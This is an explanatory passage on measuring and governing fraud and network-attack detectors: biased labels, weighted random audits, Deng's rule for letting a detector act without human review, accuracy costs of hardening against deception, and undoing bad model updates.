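Checking a detector against real labels can also mislead if the detector's own decisions determine which labels arrive. Suppose there are 100 frauds, and a detector blocks 80 and approves 20. Customers report all 20 approved frauds. The company learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent only by investigating it, and it investigates a random 10% of blocked payments, so it confirms about 8 of the 80 blocked frauds. Among confirmed cases, the detector seems to have caught 8 of 28 frauds, or 29%, when it actually caught 80%.

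Because the company chose the 10% at random, it can correct this by counting each investigated payment ten times. The 8 confirmed frauds then count as 80, which brings the estimate back to 80%. With so few cases, the estimate is sensitive to chance. If the investigators had found 5 frauds instead of 8, it would be 71%.

Prati and de Faria compared this weighting with a method that fills in each missing label with a probability. A blocked payment with a 70% chance of being fraudulent counts as 0.7 of a correct alarm and 0.3 of a false one until the real label arrives. The method requires accurate probabilities. It also requires that frauds be as likely to have a label as honest payments with the same score.

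The table shows the average error in the estimated share of attacks caught, in percentage points. The researchers simulated the audits and the delays, even for the real datasets.

| Data | Confirmed labels only | Weighted audits | Missing labels filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no delay | −43 | −3 | +1 |
| Simulated, slower labels for attacks | −44 | not tested | +9 |
| Card fraud, no delay | −43 | −0.5 | −1 |
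| Card fraud, short delay | −42 | −0.4 | −14 |
| Network attacks, short delay | −25 | 0 | −0.4 |

Filling in labels worked well on card fraud until Prati and de Faria added a delay, which made the estimate much worse. The delay averaged 300 payments, or about three minutes in that dataset, far shorter than the usual wait for fraud labels. They did not find out why the estimate got worse, and their detector was poor, with more than 99% of its alarms false. On network attacks, the method estimated the share of attacks caught almost perfectly but overstated the false positive rate by seven points.

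Weighted audits had the smallest average error on both real datasets, but they need a lot of data. With older card payments discounted so that only about the last 1,000 counted for much, the estimate was 29 points too low on average and varied widely between runs. A sample of that size contained fewer than two frauds on average. At that fraud rate, a company that audited a random 10% of all payments would need about 27,000 payments to have a 99% chance of confirming at least one fraud, and more if frauds come in bursts. Random audits can therefore give a large company a fair long-run measure of its detector, but a small company may wait a long time for a warning.

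Companies that offer AI models face similar problems when they monitor for misuse. If a monitor blocks a request, the company may never learn what the user intended, and if it allows one, any harm may happen where the company cannot see it. Experts can review a random sample of conversations, but serious misuse may be too rare to appear in it, and the reviews raise privacy concerns. False alarms also matter because most people use the models for ordinary purposes.

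### Permission to act without review

In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), Deng asks when a company has enough evidence to let a detector approve or block payments without a person checking them. High confidence is not enough, because today's payments, their scores and all the labels received so far could be the same whether every payment the detector approves today is honest or every one is fraudulent. No calculation on that information can therefore guarantee that today's approvals are safe.

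The company therefore has to assume some limit on how fast the risk can change. Deng's method starts with random audits whose labels have arrived. It calculates *U*, a cautious upper estimate of the error rate among those payments, and adds an allowance for the age of the evidence. The detector may act alone on a group of payments only if

$$U + L \times \text{average age of the labels} \le \text{maximum error rate}$$

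Here *L* is the largest rise in risk that the company expects per day or other period. All other payments go to staff.

In one example, 85 of 6,643 audited payments were fraudulent, which gives a *U* of 1.906%. The limit was 2% and *L* was zero, so the detector was allowed to approve payments in that group. It approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments, and 41 of the approved payments (1.48%) turned out to be fraudulent. But the labels were 15 days old on average, so if the company had assumed that the risk could rise by even 0.007 percentage points a day, it would have had to refuse that permission.

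The guarantee also requires the company to choose audits at random, decide which period of evidence to use before seeing the errors, and keep the detector and the candidate cutoffs fixed during the evaluation. The last condition is awkward for a monitor that keeps learning. After each update, the company would have to score the audited payments again with the new version, and it couldn't fairly reuse any that version had trained on.

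Deng tested the method on three public datasets, simulating the audits and label delays.

| | Online payments | Card payments | Bitcoin transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fraud among automatic approvals | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Share audited at random | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Label delay | 3 days | 3 hours | 3 time steps |
| Automated if risk cannot rise | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Reviewed by staff, including audits | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
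| Automated if risk can rise by 2.5% of the limit per period | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |

When *L* was zero, average fraud among automatic approvals stayed below the limit in all three datasets. A small allowance for change removed most of the automation for online and card payments. Counting frauds can also hide their cost. Among automatically approved card payments, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the number of payments.

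The review workload is low only compared with reviewing every payment. The card dataset averages about 142,000 payments a day, so reviewing 46% of them would mean roughly 65,000 reviews a day. The Worldline investigators in Carcillo and colleagues' study could check 100 alerts a day. More auditing does not always reduce the workload. For online payments, staff reviewed 27.0% of payments when the audit rate was 5%, 23.2% at 10% and 37.6% at 30%. When there are too few audits, more payments lack permission for automatic action, but the audits themselves also add work.

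Choosing *L* is the hardest part. Deng simulated cases in which the real risk was slightly above the limit. With the correct value of *L*, the method wrongly gave permission in at most 4% of runs. With half the correct value, the error rate reached 61%, and with zero it was almost 100%. Setting *L* too high is safer but allows little automation. Deng also tried to estimate *L* from past audits, but had so few that the typical upper estimates were 8 to 16 times the risk limit. A company facing fraudsters who can change methods overnight would struggle to justify any small value of *L*.

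In a fourth test, which used synthetic bank account applications, Deng expected a large allowance for change (*L*) to stop all automation. The method still automated 99.2% of decisions because its evidence was recent and left most of the risk limit unused. A company therefore can't set one value of *L* at which every system should return to human review.

### When hardening a detector costs accuracy

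Developers can train a detector to resist deception, but Hoffman argues that this often makes it less accurate on ordinary cases. Machine learning models use any pattern that improves their predictions. An image classifier might learn to recognise wolves partly by the snow in the background, so someone could fool it by adding snow to a picture of a husky. Developers can train the classifier to ignore snow, but it then has less information for telling the animals apart.

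The same can happen in security. Hoffman cites research on a detector of traffic between malware and its control servers. Training the detector on disguised traffic could make it worse at recognising undisguised traffic.

Suppose detector A catches 99% of ordinary malware but none of the malware that attackers have disguised, while detector B catches 95% of ordinary malware and 80% of disguised malware. If 10 of 1,000 malicious files are disguised, A catches about 980 and B about 949. If 100 are disguised, A catches 891 and B catches 935. The better choice depends on how many files attackers disguise, and they may start disguising more once a company chooses A.

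Hoffman's evidence comes mostly from laboratory research before 2022, so the size of the loss in a current detector is uncertain. Claims that a defence is robust also need testing by people who try to defeat that particular defence. In a 2020 study that Hoffman describes, researchers defeated 13 published defences, even though their developers had tested each one against repeated attacks. Hoffman recommends using several different detectors and some safeguards that don't rely on machine learning, so that one deception is less likely to defeat them all.

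### Undoing a bad update

A company can catch some bad updates before they take effect through shadow deployment, in which a new model runs alongside the current one and the company records its outputs without acting on them. Solozobov describes this as standard practice at large payment processors. A sudden jump in alarms would show up within hours. An increase in missed fraud could stay hidden until the labels arrived, so a shadow test long enough to find it would also delay the response to new attacks.

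Suppose a company retrains its detector every night, its labels take ten days to arrive, and the update on day 1 includes corrupted data. The company may not notice that the detector is missing more fraud until day 11, after it has built ten more versions. If each version continues from the last, as in Chen and colleagues' method, all of them may carry the fault. The company would have to restore the version from before day 1, remove the corrupted data and train again. Until it finished, the restored detector would lack everything the company had learned about attacks since that version was built. The company would also need to review the payments and accounts that the faulty versions had blocked.

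None of the three 2026 studies on proxies, audits and permission tested this kind of recovery. As a simpler fallback, Deng's method withdraws permission and sends the payments to staff. That limits the harm from a faulty detector only if enough staff are available. In the card-payment test, staff had to review every payment in at least 5% of the simulated hours.
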